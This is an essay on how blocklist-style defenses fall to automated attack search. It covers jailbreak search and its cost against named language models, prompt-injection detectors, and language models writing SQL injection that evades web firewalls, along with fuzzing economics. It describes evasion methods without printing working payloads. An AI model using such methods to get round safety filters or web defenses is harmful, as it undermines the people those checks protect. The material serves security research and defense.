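# How fast pattern-matching defenses fall to automated attackers

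## Blocklists, structural limits and how time to bypass is measured

In computer security, an enumerative defense blocks inputs or fixes flaws by matching them to known bad cases or to patterns learned from such cases. Antivirus software is a familiar example. The vendor collects malicious programs, derives a signature from each, and sends the signatures to customers' machines, which block any program that matches. A structural control is a limit built into a system that removes an ability regardless of the input. For example, the hardware in every modern laptop keeps each running program inside its own region of memory, so a faulty or hostile instruction in a game cannot directly access a password manager's data.

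An enumerative defense leaves gaps between the cases it lists, and an attacker who keeps trying variations may find one. A structural control has no such gaps if it is built correctly. How much this difference matters depends on how fast the attacker can try variations, and programs now do much of the trying. An automated searcher is a program that proposes attacks, observes the results and tries again without a person choosing each step. Time to bypass is the number of hours, queries or dollars the search uses to find the first attack that gets past the defense.

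Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, described a simple form of the memory limit. A hardware register holds the lowest address a program may use and the number of locations it may use from there. Circuitry between the processor and the memory checks every reference against that range. The program cannot widen its own range, because only a supervisor program, running with a special privilege bit switched on, can load the register. The check does not depend on telling a malicious program from a harmless one, so disguising the program does not help the attacker. The remaining risk is that the supervisor loads the wrong numbers and gives a program access to memory it should not have.

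### Cases in between

Many real defenses are only partly like blocklists. To build a learned classifier, engineers train a model to tell examples of attacks from harmless inputs, so that it can block an attack that appears on nobody's list. Several detectors for prompt injection (instructions hidden in material a language model reads, which turn it against its user's purpose) work this way. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes three, each a small language model fine-tuned on benign prompts and known attacks. Such a classifier can catch more attacks than a list would, but its training examples still determine what it treats as suspicious, and attackers have good reason to write attacks that don't resemble them. Tightening the classifier to catch attacks that read like routine text also blocks more routine text.

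Patching combines structural and enumerative defense in a different way. A correct patch is a small structural repair that removes one flaw, so no input, however disguised, can exploit it again. But maintainers patch only the flaws that someone has found, one at a time, so a series of patches is an enumerative defense.

Allowlists, which permit only named programs, addresses or request formats, are harder to classify. They rely on a list, but they also impose a structural limit, because an unlisted program does not run, so an attacker gains nothing by writing a new one. The protection still depends on what the permitted items can do, since a permitted browser, for example, can open hostile pages.

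Saltzer and Schroeder preferred listing who is permitted to listing who is forbidden, a principle they traced to E. Glaser in 1965. They preferred it partly because mistakes in a list of permitted people are easier to notice. A legitimate user who is left off will complain and the administrator will fix it, but if an attacker is left off a list of forbidden people, quite possibly nobody will notice.

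### Ranum's argument and the replies

In *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005), the firewall designer Marcus Ranum argued for listing the software allowed to run instead of listing known threats. He called the latter "enumerating badness" and ranked it second of the six ideas, behind "default permit", the policy of allowing whatever nobody has forbidden. A typical antivirus package at the time recognized more than 75,000 viruses, and analysts estimated that 200 to 700 new malicious items appeared each month. Ranum had about 30 legitimate applications on his own machine, and he argued that anyone who has to maintain a list should maintain the shorter one.

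Ranum also described a client with a banking website who wanted its load-balancer, the device that spreads web traffic across servers, to divert known attacks to a dead end. He persuaded the client to do the reverse. The device compared each request with a complete list of correctly structured addresses and sent everything else to a locked-down server that held only images and error pages. The site, he wrote, "has withstood the test of time quite well". This is one site, described by the man who advised on it, and he gave no count of attacks. Still, the design shows how the device could divert a new worm before anyone had identified it.

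Ranum had the same complaint about patching. By his rough count, Internet Explorer had needed two or three security fixes a month for ten years, or between 240 and 360 in total, and it still needed more. He contrasted it with the mail servers Postfix and qmail, whose designers had split them into compartments with separate permissions. Both had a history of very few bugs.

He anticipated the objection that a company's network is too complicated for anyone to list what it needs, and replied by asking how a chief technology officer could hold that title without knowing what the technology was doing. That reply does not make the list any easier to write. In *Re: Hacking: As American as Apple Cider*, a mailing-list reply that accepted much of the essay, the security consultant Dinis Cruz (2005) argued that the owners of most moderately complex systems do not know in detail what resources their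 software needs or what valid traffic looks like, so they cannot permit only legitimate activity.

Schneier (2011), in *Schneier-Ranum Face-Off on Whitelisting and Blacklisting*, argued that a blocklist takes no extra labor on a computer, since software can run it "largely for free", and that applications are so varied that confining most users to a fixed set makes little sense. He thought allowlists suited constrained machines, such as those in hotel lobbies, and closed ones such as the iPhone, where Apple approves the applications and the user gives up some liberty. In *Is Antivirus Dead?*, from another exchange with Ranum, Schneier said he usually answers a choice between two protections by recommending both, but warned that there is often no time or money for both.

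Cruz's other reply is more relevant to time to bypass. He imagined a flaw that developers know about but need two weeks to patch across thousands of systems, and an attack that looks unlike any normal traffic. Defenders could deploy a filter signature within hours or days to protect all those systems in the meantime. He granted that attackers might find another way to exploit the same flaw. The filter's value therefore depends on how long they take to find one, compared with the two weeks needed to patch, and neither he nor Ranum measured that time.

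Ranum's counting also does not apply to every setting. The proper questions for a chatbot cannot be listed the way the proper addresses on a bank's website can, so the chatbot's defenders must either work from examples of bad questions or limit what it can do.

### What an automated searcher does

Nasr and colleagues find that attack methods that look quite different share a four-step loop. The attacker proposes a candidate attack, tests it on the target, scores the result, and uses the score to revise the next proposal. Gradient methods use the target model's internal calculations to estimate which changes in wording would help. Reinforcement learning rewards an attacking model for candidates that come closer to success, so that it produces more like them. Evolutionary search keeps the better candidates and mutates them, sometimes using a language model to suggest the mutations. People who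 write jailbreaks (inputs that make a language model give content it is meant to refuse) by hand follow the same loop more slowly.

How well an automated attacker can refine its attempts depends on the feedback it gets. Access to a model's internals provides a great deal of information, a detector's confidence score shows whether the last change helped, and a bare refusal reveals very little. Some attackers instead draw new candidates at random, which wastes attempts but requires no feedback beyond knowing when to stop.

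Automation reduces the effort all this takes, even if the program tries nothing a person wouldn't have thought of. Saltzer and Schroeder used passwords to illustrate this effort, which they called the "work factor" of getting around a mechanism. There are 26^4, or 456,976, passwords of four letters. Someone typing one every ten seconds at a terminal would need about 53 days to try them all, and they allowed that such a password might be adequate against that attacker. A computer that tests a million a second can try them all in under half a second.

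*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported in November that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen AI-assisted attacks increase since September. The agency said that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools didn't let the typical attacker do anything previously impossible for them. It said attackers had become faster and more persistent, and were operating at larger scale and lower cost.

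### Queries, hours, dollars and success rates

Researchers report the effort of a bypass in several units, and there is no fixed rate of exchange between them.

For jailbreaks, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fair ASR* for counting queries to the target model. Every method that works from outside the model has to make these queries, anyone can count them, and providers can restrict them through rate limits and account suspensions. But the count leaves out much of the work that some methods do. Across five target models, with a cap of 100 queries per request, a method called ReNeLLM averaged 3.9 queries and one called Best-of-N averaged 42.5. ReNeLLM needed fewer queries because it has a second language model rewrite each request, often repeatedly, before sending it to the target, while Best-of-N varies the prompt at random and needs no second model.

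The number of hours a bypass takes depends on the attacker's equipment and access. Ten machines working in parallel cut the time by a factor of ten, and a rate limit lengthens it, but neither changes the number of queries needed.

Measuring bypass in dollars lets a defender compare the result with what an attacker can likely spend. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as one that succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one dangerous subject area, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Random search over combinations of known techniques cost about $58 per universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the paper gives only a lower bound for those models, and the true cost may be unlimited. These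 costs depend as much on how the attacker searches as on the defense. On Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 randomly drawn combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 385 of 500 combinations that experts put together. The cost would also fall if the provider charged less per query, even if its safeguards stayed the same.

The attack success rate is the share of attack goals achieved within a set number of tries. It means little unless that number is reported, because which attack is stronger can depend on it. He et al. compared Best-of-N with TAP, which uses a language model to refine its prompts, on a small open model. TAP led by 60.5% to 43.5% at 5 queries per goal, but Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5% at 100.

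*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how counting any success across many tries can make comparisons misleading. If one try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. When p is 1%, 392 tries give a 98% chance. The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison in which one method scored 89% with 392 responses per goal to pick from, while its rival scored 31% with a single response. The automated judges that decide what counts as a success also add errors. In one of the paper's examples, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, but a judge that is 80% accurate on both gives measured success rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other.

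*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes adjusting the success rate by giving less credit to successes that took more queries. Its weights still give a success that uses the whole query budget at least 0.8 of the credit for an immediate one, so the adjusted rate reflects little of the difference in effort. A curve of success rate against budget, which He and colleagues recommend, keeps more of this information. Some success rates come from tests that weren't designed to measure effort. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defense breaks at all, not how hard it is to break.

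### A worked example

If every attack attempt has the same chance p of getting past a filter, regardless of earlier attempts, the first success takes 1/p tries on average. For a filter that lets through one attempt in 10,000, that is 10,000 tries. A person making 20 tries an hour would need 500 hours on average, or about three months of full-time work. A program making 10 tries a second would need about 17 minutes on average.

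| Tries allowed | Chance of at least one success | Time at 20 an hour | Time at 10 a second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1% | 5 hours | 10 seconds |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 50 hours | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| 10,000 | 63% | 500 hours | about 17 minutes |
| 30,000 | 95% | 1,500 hours | 50 minutes |

A single search may take far fewer or far more tries than the mean. Half of all searches would succeed within about 6,930 tries, and one in twenty would still be running after nearly 30,000. A tester who stopped at 100 tries per goal would report a success rate of 1% and might call the filter strong.

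The gap between the two attackers is wider in cost than in time. If the person's time costs $50 an hour and the program's queries cost a tenth of a cent each, the average search costs $25,000 by hand and $10 by machine. If the defender makes the filter ten times tighter, the person would need about two and a half years of work and would probably give up, while the program would still need less than three hours.

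If p is zero, 1/p is undefined and faster attempts don't help. Saltzer and Schroeder described this case when they wrote that many protection mechanisms may be logically impossible to defeat by systematic attack. The attacker can then only wait for a hardware failure or look for an implementation error, and they thought it very difficult to estimate how long either would take.

The arithmetic assumes that tries are independent and equally likely to work, but in real searches the odds can rise or fall. A searcher that learns from its scores improves its chances as it goes, while one that keeps submitting near-copies of a failed attempt gains less from each. The defender may also notice the first thousand tries and close the account. When some goals or flaws are much easier than others, the searcher succeeds with the easy ones early, and the average is a poor guide to the rest.

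## Web application firewalls tested by automated attack generators

A web application firewall inspects each request before it reaches a website and blocks those that look like attacks. It is a convenient test case because a researcher can install one on a laptop, send it a million requests and count how many get through. Most published tests use SQL injection or cross-site scripting, two attacks in which a visitor's text runs as code.

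Many websites keep their data in a database and query it in a language called SQL. A carelessly written login page pastes whatever the visitor types into a prewritten SQL command. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL instead of a name, the database runs that too, and may return every user's record instead of one. Parameterized queries prevent this by sending the typed text separately from the command, so the database never runs it. Cross-site scripting targets other visitors. For example, an attacker posts a comment containing a script, and the browsers of people who view the comment run the script as if it were part of the site. The script can then steal the cookie that keeps a visitor logged in. Researchers call the hostile text in either attack a payload.

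### How a firewall scores a request

ModSecurity and Coraza are open-source engines that check requests against rules, each describing a suspicious pattern. Both commonly use the Core Rule Set from OWASP, a nonprofit web security project. *WAPP* (2026) explains that the rule set uses anomaly scoring, in which every match adds to a total and the firewall blocks the request if the total gets too high. The administrator also chooses a "paranoia level". Level 1 is the default, and higher levels switch on stricter rules that catch more attacks but also block more legitimate requests.

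A learned firewall uses a trained classifier instead of written rules. The classifier scores each request from 0 to 1, and the firewall blocks any request that scores above a threshold. These classifiers vary widely in quality. Qu, Ling and colleagues (2024), in *AdvSQLi*, tested WAF-Brain, an open-source prototype that several studies use as a target. When set to block 1% of harmless requests, it missed 31% of the undisguised attacks in one public collection and 63% in another. Two models the researchers trained themselves missed at most 0.1% when also set to block 1% of harmless requests.

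Measured pass rates for rule-based firewalls vary even more, because they depend on the payloads as well as the rules. In *Protecting Web Applications using a Multimodal AI-based System* (2026), a standard commercial scanner sent 901 SQL injection inputs to a site behind ModSecurity at its default level, and the firewall missed 109 (12%). In *RAT*, Amouei, Rezvani and Fateh (2023) generated 2.4 million SQL injections from a grammar, and ModSecurity let through only 0.007%. The rule versions also differed, but a gap of more than a thousandfold suggests that a firewall's pass rate is meaningful only alongside the attacks used to measure it.

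### Many ways to write the same attack

A pattern-matching filter checks the text of a request, while the database executes what that text means. SQL ignores the capitalization of keywords, treats tabs and line breaks like spaces, skips comments, and allows the same number or condition to be written in many ways. Two payloads can therefore look almost entirely different and do the same thing. *WAF-A-MoLE* (Demetrio and Costa, 2020) describes a program that automatically applies seven kinds of these rewrites.

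Rewriting can also break a payload. Qu and colleagues ran about 10,000 rewritten payloads from each of two tools, WAF-A-MoLE and their own AdvSQLi, on six deliberately vulnerable web services. After four rounds of rewriting, half of the WAF-A-MoLE payloads no longer worked, because the tool uses simple text substitution and sometimes damages a longer word that contains the target word. AdvSQLi parses the payload into a tree and replaces only complete units with equivalents, and all of its payloads still worked. Broken payloads make results in this literature harder to interpret, since a firewall may let a payload through precisely because it is no longer an attack.

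Attackers can also leave the payload unchanged and alter the request that carries it. *WAFFLED* (2025) demonstrates this against combinations of popular firewalls and frameworks, using requests that the firewall and the web application parse differently. Qu and colleagues found a simple case in ModSecurity, which missed 0.1% of one collection's payloads when they arrived as ordinary parameters in a web address, but 20% when they arrived in the same position as JSON, a common data format. A ModSecurity researcher told them this was not a malfunction, because the engine is designed not to parse JSON there.

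### From random mutation to guided search

WAF-A-MoLE starts from a payload that the target classifier flags with full confidence. It rewrites the payload, runs the classifier again, keeps versions that lower the score, and continues from the lowest-scoring one. Demetrio and Costa compared one run of this guided search with the best result of 100 runs that applied the same rewritings at random. Random rewriting quickly lowered WAF-Brain's confidence. It made no progress against the four versions of SQLiGoT, a classifier that represents each query as a graph of its parts, but guided search evaded all of them.

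That method requires a score, but a deployed firewall usually shows only whether it blocked the request. RAT needs only that result. It sorts a large collection of payloads into groups that share fragments of text, 25 for SQL injection and 46 for cross-site scripting. It chooses groups mostly at random at first, then increasingly favors those that have produced bypasses. Within a group, it picks the payload that has least in common with the ones already blocked. This works because payloads that pass tend to resemble each other, so most of the bypasses are in a few groups.

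In the collection, 0.007% of the SQL injections passed ModSecurity, so finding one by random picks would take about 14,000 tries on average. RAT averaged 142 failed tries, about a hundredth as many. For cross-site scripting, 0.015% of the attacks passed, and RAT averaged 581 failed tries, compared with about 6,700 for random picks. Amouei and colleagues measured 0.74 seconds per request for SQL injection and 0.39 for cross-site scripting when testing another firewall over the internet. At those speeds, the average search would take just under two minutes for SQL injection and just under four for cross-site scripting.

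Guidance helps much less against a weak filter. The other firewall was a customized ModSecurity that protected a real educational service holding thousands of students' private data. Random picks got their first SQL injection past it after about five failures, while RAT failed about eight times first.

These times matter for Cruz's argument that a filter can protect systems during the two weeks developers need for a patch. If an automated searcher can find a bypass in two minutes, the filter mainly stops attackers who don't use such a tool. But Amouei and colleagues tested the firewall with no application behind it, so some of their bypasses may have been harmless. A real attacker also needs a payload that fits the particular flaw, so finding a working attack probably takes longer.

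AdvSQLi attempts this harder task of getting a given payload through with its function intact. It searches for sequences of rewritings with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many continuations and spends more effort on the promising ones. Against ModSecurity, it needed about 10 queries per success, compared with about 30 for a randomized version of WAF-A-MoLE on the same payloads. But it succeeded with only about 11% of the payloads sent as ordinary URL parameters. It succeeded with about 80% against F5's commercial firewall, which let through more than 40% of the attacks unaltered. All seven firewall services in the test were vulnerable to some degree.

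### Language models as generators

*Adversarial SQL Injection Generation with LLM-Based Architectures* (Karakoc and Yilmaz, 2026) is the largest test of language models as generators of attacks on firewalls. Karakoc and Yilmaz compared seven generators on ten firewalls: two machine-learning prototypes, ModSecurity and Coraza each at paranoia levels 1 to 3, and the commercial services of Cloudflare and Amazon Web Services (AWS). They also sent all the payloads to a vulnerable application with a MySQL database to see which ones ran.

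Three of the generators are versions of RADAGAS, built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. RADAGAS looks up passages in a collection of published attack techniques, has the model write new payloads from them, and discards payloads that fail on a test database or too closely resemble earlier ones. A fourth, RefleXQLi, uses GPT-4o to plan its evasion in four steps, while a second copy of GPT-4o rejects payloads that look malicious and outputs an explanation. The other three are baselines: the payload list of the standard tool sqlmap, GPT-4o with no special prompting, and a reimplementation of GenSQLi, an earlier system that mutates templates.

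The study's 240 experiments were five runs of each of 48 RADAGAS settings. Each run produced 1,000 payloads, 240,000 in total, and each of the other four generators added 5,000. About 200,000 valid payloads each went to all eleven targets, making 2.2 million tests. The table gives the percentage of payloads that passed each firewall, and the last column gives the percentage that ran on the database.

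| Generator | WAF-Brain | CNN-WAF | ModSecurity, level 1 | ModSecurity, level 2 | Coraza, level 1 | Cloudflare | AWS | Ran on MySQL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RADAGAS, GPT-4o | 74.56 | 61.72 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 49.50 | 0.00 | 64.20 |
| RADAGAS, DeepSeek-R1 | 92.49 | 78.39 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 10.18 | 0.42 | 60.96 |
| RADAGAS, Claude 3.7 | 78.20 | 80.48 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 14.70 | 4.98 | 60.52 |
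| RefleXQLi | 85.77 | 70.01 | 5.70 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 10.39 | 33.00 | 27.80 |
| GenSQLi | 56.98 | 57.40 | 16.26 | 0.28 | 14.74 | 20.58 | 16.18 | 36.96 |
| sqlmap's list | 38.18 | 50.72 | 12.94 | 0.00 | 11.54 | 13.70 | 14.96 | 23.12 |
| GPT-4o alone | 60.28 | 51.16 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 7.28 | 0.92 | 21.44 |

The new generators did much better against the learned firewalls, reaching 92.49% on WAF-Brain, than against the rule-based ones, where they stayed between 0 and 5.70%. Karakoc and Yilmaz attribute the low rates to RADAGAS's use of published attacks, which the established rules cover well. They also point out that both learned firewalls are research prototypes trained on public data and that commercial ones may be stronger. WAF-Brain missed many undisguised attacks in the earlier tests, so the 92% is weak evidence about learned filters in general.

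The two older methods got a larger share of their payloads past ModSecurity at level 1 than the new ones did, with 12.94% for sqlmap's list and 16.26% for GenSQLi. Karakoc and Yilmaz sorted GenSQLi's 813 bypasses by hand and found that 11% were malformed and 29% contained only always-true conditions, which they did not consider a real threat. Without those two groups, just under 10% of GenSQLi's payloads got through. At levels 2 and 3, no generator in the table got more than 2.1% of its payloads past either engine.

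Over the ten actual firewalls, RefleXQLi has the highest average bypass rate, 20.6%, while RADAGAS with GPT-4o averages 18.6%, about the same as GenSQLi. The study's headline figure for RADAGAS with GPT-4o is 22.73%, the highest of the seven generators, but that average counts the MySQL column as an eleventh firewall. This raises a generator's score for writing payloads that run, whether or not they bypass a firewall. Repeated payloads also affect the rates. Only 23% of the payloads from RADAGAS with GPT-4o were unique, so its 49.5% bypass rate on Cloudflare may come from a fairly small number of distinct attacks, which a few new rules could stop.

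A pass rate of 5.70% means that about one payload in 18 gets past the firewall. If none of 5,000 independent payloads pass, the true rate could still be as high as 0.06% (at 95% confidence), or one in about 1,700. At that rate, a program making ten tries a second would average one bypass about every three minutes. Some bypasses may not work as attacks. Only 28% of RefleXQLi's payloads ran, and the study reports passing and running separately, so the pass rates don't show how many payloads did both.

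### Why a cross-site scripting study found 79%

*GenXSS* (2025) seems to contradict these results. It used GPT-4o and Google's Gemini Pro to write cross-site scripting payloads and tested them against ModSecurity with a slightly newer version of the Core Rule Set. Of the 220 payloads that worked on a vulnerable test application, 174 (79%) got past the firewall.

The other studies don't support the type of attack as the main explanation. Cross-site scripting does give an attacker more to vary than a single database query, because browsers run scripts from many places in a page. But on ModSecurity, RAT needed about four times as many tries to find its first cross-site scripting bypass as its first SQL injection bypass. In *WAFBooster*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) sent machine-generated payloads to ModSecurity, which rejected 55% of the cross-site scripting and only 16% of the SQL injection.

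The starting payloads probably matter more. GenXSS gave its models four handmade payloads already known to get past the firewall. In a follow-up experiment, Karakoc and Yilmaz similarly gave RefleXQLi eleven payloads from the GenSQLi paper. Its pass rate on ModSecurity at level 1 rose from 5.70% to 50.19%, and 98% of its payloads now ran on the database, so at least 48% did both. Without a language model, the eleven payloads averaged a 29% pass rate across the study's eleven targets, and RefleXQLi raised that to 36%. A large part of the success therefore came from bypasses that people had already found.

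A set of confirmed bypasses is also a form of feedback, because it gives the generator some information at the start about what a firewall blocks. Karakoc and Yilmaz did not give their generators any information about which payloads a firewall had blocked, and RefleXQLi's second model only predicts what a firewall would reject. RAT and AdvSQLi receive the firewall's actual result after every try. A language model that did the same would presumably do better than the models in either study.

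GenXSS also counts only working payloads, while the main SQL injection results include many that do nothing. GenXSS does not state the paranoia level, which can decide the outcome. At level 2, none of the seeded RefleXQLi payloads passed. The fairest comparison is therefore between 79% for cross-site scripting at an unknown level and about 50% for seeded SQL injection at level 1, the lowest. That gap is much smaller than the one between 79% and 5.70%. The engine also matters, since Coraza at level 1, with the same version of the rules, let through only 0.02% of the seeded payloads. Karakoc and Yilmaz don't explain this difference.

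All the language models in both studies are old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-4o came out in 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025. The figures are therefore better read as a lower bound on what current models can do against these firewalls than as an estimate.

### Automatic repair, and whether it lasts

Defenders can use the same tools to find bypasses and write new rules against them. GenXSS grouped its 174 successful payloads by similarity and had a language model write rules for the groups. Fifteen new rules blocked 86% of the payloads.

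WAFBooster automates both finding payloads that bypass a firewall and writing signatures to block them. It trains a stand-in model to imitate the firewall's verdicts, so that most of the testing doesn't burden the real one. A neural network then generates variations on payloads that the firewall already blocks. WAFBooster finds fragments shared by the variations that get past both the stand-in and the real firewall, and turns those fragments into signatures. With these signatures, eight firewalls rejected an average of 96% of the generated payloads, up from 21%, and blocked no harmless requests.

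Some of the improvement may come from blocking payloads that were never dangerous. Before testing a payload, WAFBooster compares its words with common SQL keywords and accepts misspellings within a few letters as plausible evasions, although a database would reject a misspelled keyword. Wu and colleagues say they checked payloads in controlled environments but concede that it is hard to confirm that every bypass is usable. The harmless traffic came partly from a 2010 collection of automated requests to an online shop, so the absence of false alarms may not hold on a site where people write freely.

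A bigger problem is that neither study reports letting an attacker respond to the repair. GenXSS tested its rules on the same 174 payloads it had derived them from, and WAFBooster tested its signatures on payloads from its own generator. Both results show that a defender can quickly block the attacks just found, but an attacker could need anything from minutes to months to bypass the repaired firewalls.

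Qu and colleagues retrained one of their own learned filters with 1,341 successful payloads added to its training data, then attacked it again with payloads it had not seen. AdvSQLi's success rate fell from 26% to 18%, but the model's accuracy on ordinary requests and attacks also fell, from 99.9% to 96.1%. *ModSec-AdvLearn* (2023) reports a larger gain, with robustness improving by up to 85% against SQL injections refined by repeated queries. It uses a hybrid approach in which a learning algorithm selects and weights Core Rule Set rules, with evasive payloads included in its training data.

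The clearest retest of automatically written rules comes from outside web firewalls. *CAITLYN* (2026) describes a system that writes rules to detect attacks on language-model agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. Its designers took 113 attacks the new rules had blocked and gave an automated rewriter the text of the rules and five tries per attack. In 50 cases, the rules matched something the attack needed, such as the name of its target, so rewriting could not get the attack through. Of the other 63, the rewriter got 38 past the rules. The designers then gave the system those 38 so it could write more rules, and they report that it closed such gaps quickly.

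The split between 50 and 63 suggests that a signature can last if it matches something the attack can't work without. A rule that matches only the wording fails once the attack is reworded. SQL injection has few indispensable words, so rewriting a query in an equivalent form works well against rules meant to detect it.

Firewall makers can also follow Ranum's advice and list what is allowed. WAPP learns from live traffic what each form field normally contains and rejects everything else. On narrow fields, it blocked attacks that had got past the Core Rule Set. However, an attacker can send malicious traffic during the learning period. On one username field, the learned policy failed badly when 0.5% of the training requests were malicious. Filtering out suspicious requests first made the learning considerably more resistant. On a free-text field, the policy let attacks through even when all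 the training traffic was clean, because ordinary writing needs the characters that attacks use.

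## Fuzzing and the rising cost of each new bug

A defender can also run the attacker's search first and fix whatever it finds. Software developers do this with fuzzing, feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs and watching for failures. *Raise or Check?* (Kato, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the technique dates from around 1990, when Miller and colleagues ran 88 programs on random strings of characters and crashed more than 24% of them. Developers have since fuzzed some programs almost daily for years, and the records show how the effort needed to find the next flaw changes as the search goes on.

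### How a coverage-guided fuzzer works

Purely random input rarely gets far into a program. An image viewer, for example, may reject any file that doesn't start with four particular bytes. Four bytes have 256^4, or about 4.3 billion, possible combinations, so random guessing would need that many tries on average. A coverage-guided fuzzer records which parts of the program each input causes to run. If the viewer checks the bytes one at a time, an input with the right first byte gets slightly further, and the fuzzer keeps it to build on. The fuzzer then needs about 256 tries per byte, or roughly 1,000 in total, assuming it always changes the right byte.

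Ding and Le Goues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, set out the procedure:

1. The developer supplies some starting inputs, called seeds, and a fuzz target, a function that passes the fuzzer's data to the code under test.
2. The fuzzer picks an input from its pool and changes it, perhaps by flipping a bit or increasing a number.
3. It runs the program on the changed input, recording which code runs and whether an error occurs.
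4. If there is an error, the fuzzer reports it and saves the input that caused it.
5. If there is no error but the input reached new code, the fuzzer adds it to the pool.
6. It returns to step 2 until its time runs out.

Many memory errors do not crash a program on their own, so developers usually compile the program with sanitizers. These are extra checks that report an error as soon as it occurs, such as a read past the end of a block of memory.

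Most of these errors would be hard to turn into an exploit. Of the 23,907 bugs that Ding and Le Goues studied, 52% mainly made a program crash, hang or run out of memory. Only 2% allowed an input to write past the end of a memory buffer, which can let an attacker run their own code.

Fixing the flaws a fuzzer finds is still an enumerative defense, because nobody knows how many it missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) contrasts fuzzing with formal verification, which can prove that a program has no flaw of a given type on any input. Even a year of fuzzing that finds no flaws does not prove that the program has none.

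### Faster rediscovery, slower discovery

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how the number of bugs found grows with computing power. They ran two popular fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They fuzzed 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz, Google's public fuzzing service, for six hours each, four times over. Another 25 programs each contained a known vulnerability, so they could count how many of the 25 vulnerabilities a fuzzer had found at any moment. They ran AFL on the other six programs for at least four days at a time.

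They reached two conclusions, which they call empirical laws:

- Finding the same bugs faster takes proportionally more machines. With twice the machines, a fuzzer finds them in half the time.
- Finding more bugs in the same time takes exponentially more machines. Each doubling of the machines adds roughly the same small number of new bugs.

The second law is supported by the data, which fit straight lines very well when the number of machines is on a logarithmic scale. For the known vulnerabilities, the line explained 97% to 99% of the variation. On three of the six programs tested with AFL, returns fell even faster than the law predicts. For one, the network analyzer Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did.

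Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines by taking the record of a six-hour run and dividing every time in it, for example by eight to represent 45 minutes on eight machines. The first law follows almost automatically from this procedure. The procedure also assumes that machines share every useful input instantly. In a preliminary test with 32 fuzzers running in parallel, those that didn't share inputs scaled little better than fuzzers that ignore coverage. Real fuzzing should therefore need more machines than the laws suggest.

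### Why each new bug costs more

The explanation comes from ecology. Böhme's earlier paper compared a fuzzer to a biologist sampling insects in a rain forest. Each input is one captured insect, and each bug is a species. The first few traps catch the common species, and after that most of the insects caught belong to species the biologist has already seen.

Suppose that each input has probability pᵢ of triggering bug i. The chance that n inputs all miss the bug is (1 − pᵢ)^n, so the expected number of different bugs found in n inputs is

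S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^n],

where the sum runs over all the bugs in the program. Take a program with ten bugs. One input in 10 triggers the first bug, one in 100 the second, one in 1,000 the third, and so on to one in 10 billion. The table gives the chance of having found each of the first four bugs, and the expected total for all ten.

| Inputs | 1-in-10 bug | 1-in-100 bug | 1-in-1,000 bug | 1-in-10,000 bug | Expected bugs found |
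| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.76 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 1.74 |
| 1,000 | 100% | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% | 2.74 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | over 99.9% | 63% | 3.74 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of inputs a fuzzer tries finds one more bug. After n inputs, the fuzzer has almost certainly found any bug triggered by much more than one input in n, and has almost certainly missed any bug much rarer than that. Multiplying n by ten moves that boundary past one more bug.

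At 1,000 inputs a second, a single machine needs about 17 minutes on average to find a bug that one in a million inputs triggers, 12 days for one in a billion and 32 years for one in a trillion. If the machine costs five cents an hour, finding the one-in-a-billion bug costs about $14 and the one-in-a-trillion bug about $14,000.

The result depends on how the probabilities are spread. If each input had a one in 1,000 chance of finding each of the ten bugs, the first 1,000 inputs would find about six of them and 10,000 would almost certainly find them all. Böhme and Falk make the same point. They infer from their straight lines that the chances of finding real bugs follow a power law, with a few common bugs and many rare ones. They also simulated up to 1,000 bugs with chances spread evenly over many powers of two, and got curves like the measured ones. They describe the simulation as an explanation,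 not a proof.

The formula also assumes that each pᵢ is fixed, which is true only if the fuzzer doesn't learn from earlier inputs. A coverage-guided fuzzer changes the pᵢ every time it adds an input to its pool. The straight lines come from fuzzers of this kind, so the pattern seems to hold even when the pᵢ change, but there is no derivation of it for these fuzzers.

Ecologists also estimate how likely the next capture is to be a new species, mainly from the number of species they have seen only once or twice. Böhme proposed using the same method to estimate the risk that remains after a fuzzer has found no bugs. He tested such estimators on six programs with AFL, over a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing, and found them reasonably accurate. But he and his colleagues later found that existing methods significantly underestimate the remaining risk for coverage-guided fuzzers.

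### What is left for an attacker with the same fuzzer

Suppose a defender runs N inputs and fixes every bug they trigger, and an attacker then runs M inputs of the same kind on the repaired program. If S(n) is the expected number of distinct bugs that n inputs trigger, the attacker can expect to find S(N + M) − S(N) bugs, the same number the defender could have expected to find by running another M inputs.

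In the ten-bug program, a defender who runs a million inputs expects to fix 5.7 bugs. An attacker who then runs 100,000 inputs expects to find only 0.05. With a million inputs, as many as the defender ran, the attacker expects to find 0.33, and with ten million, just over one. The defender's early start therefore helps a lot, because finding a first bug takes the attacker as many inputs as finding a sixth or seventh would take the defender.

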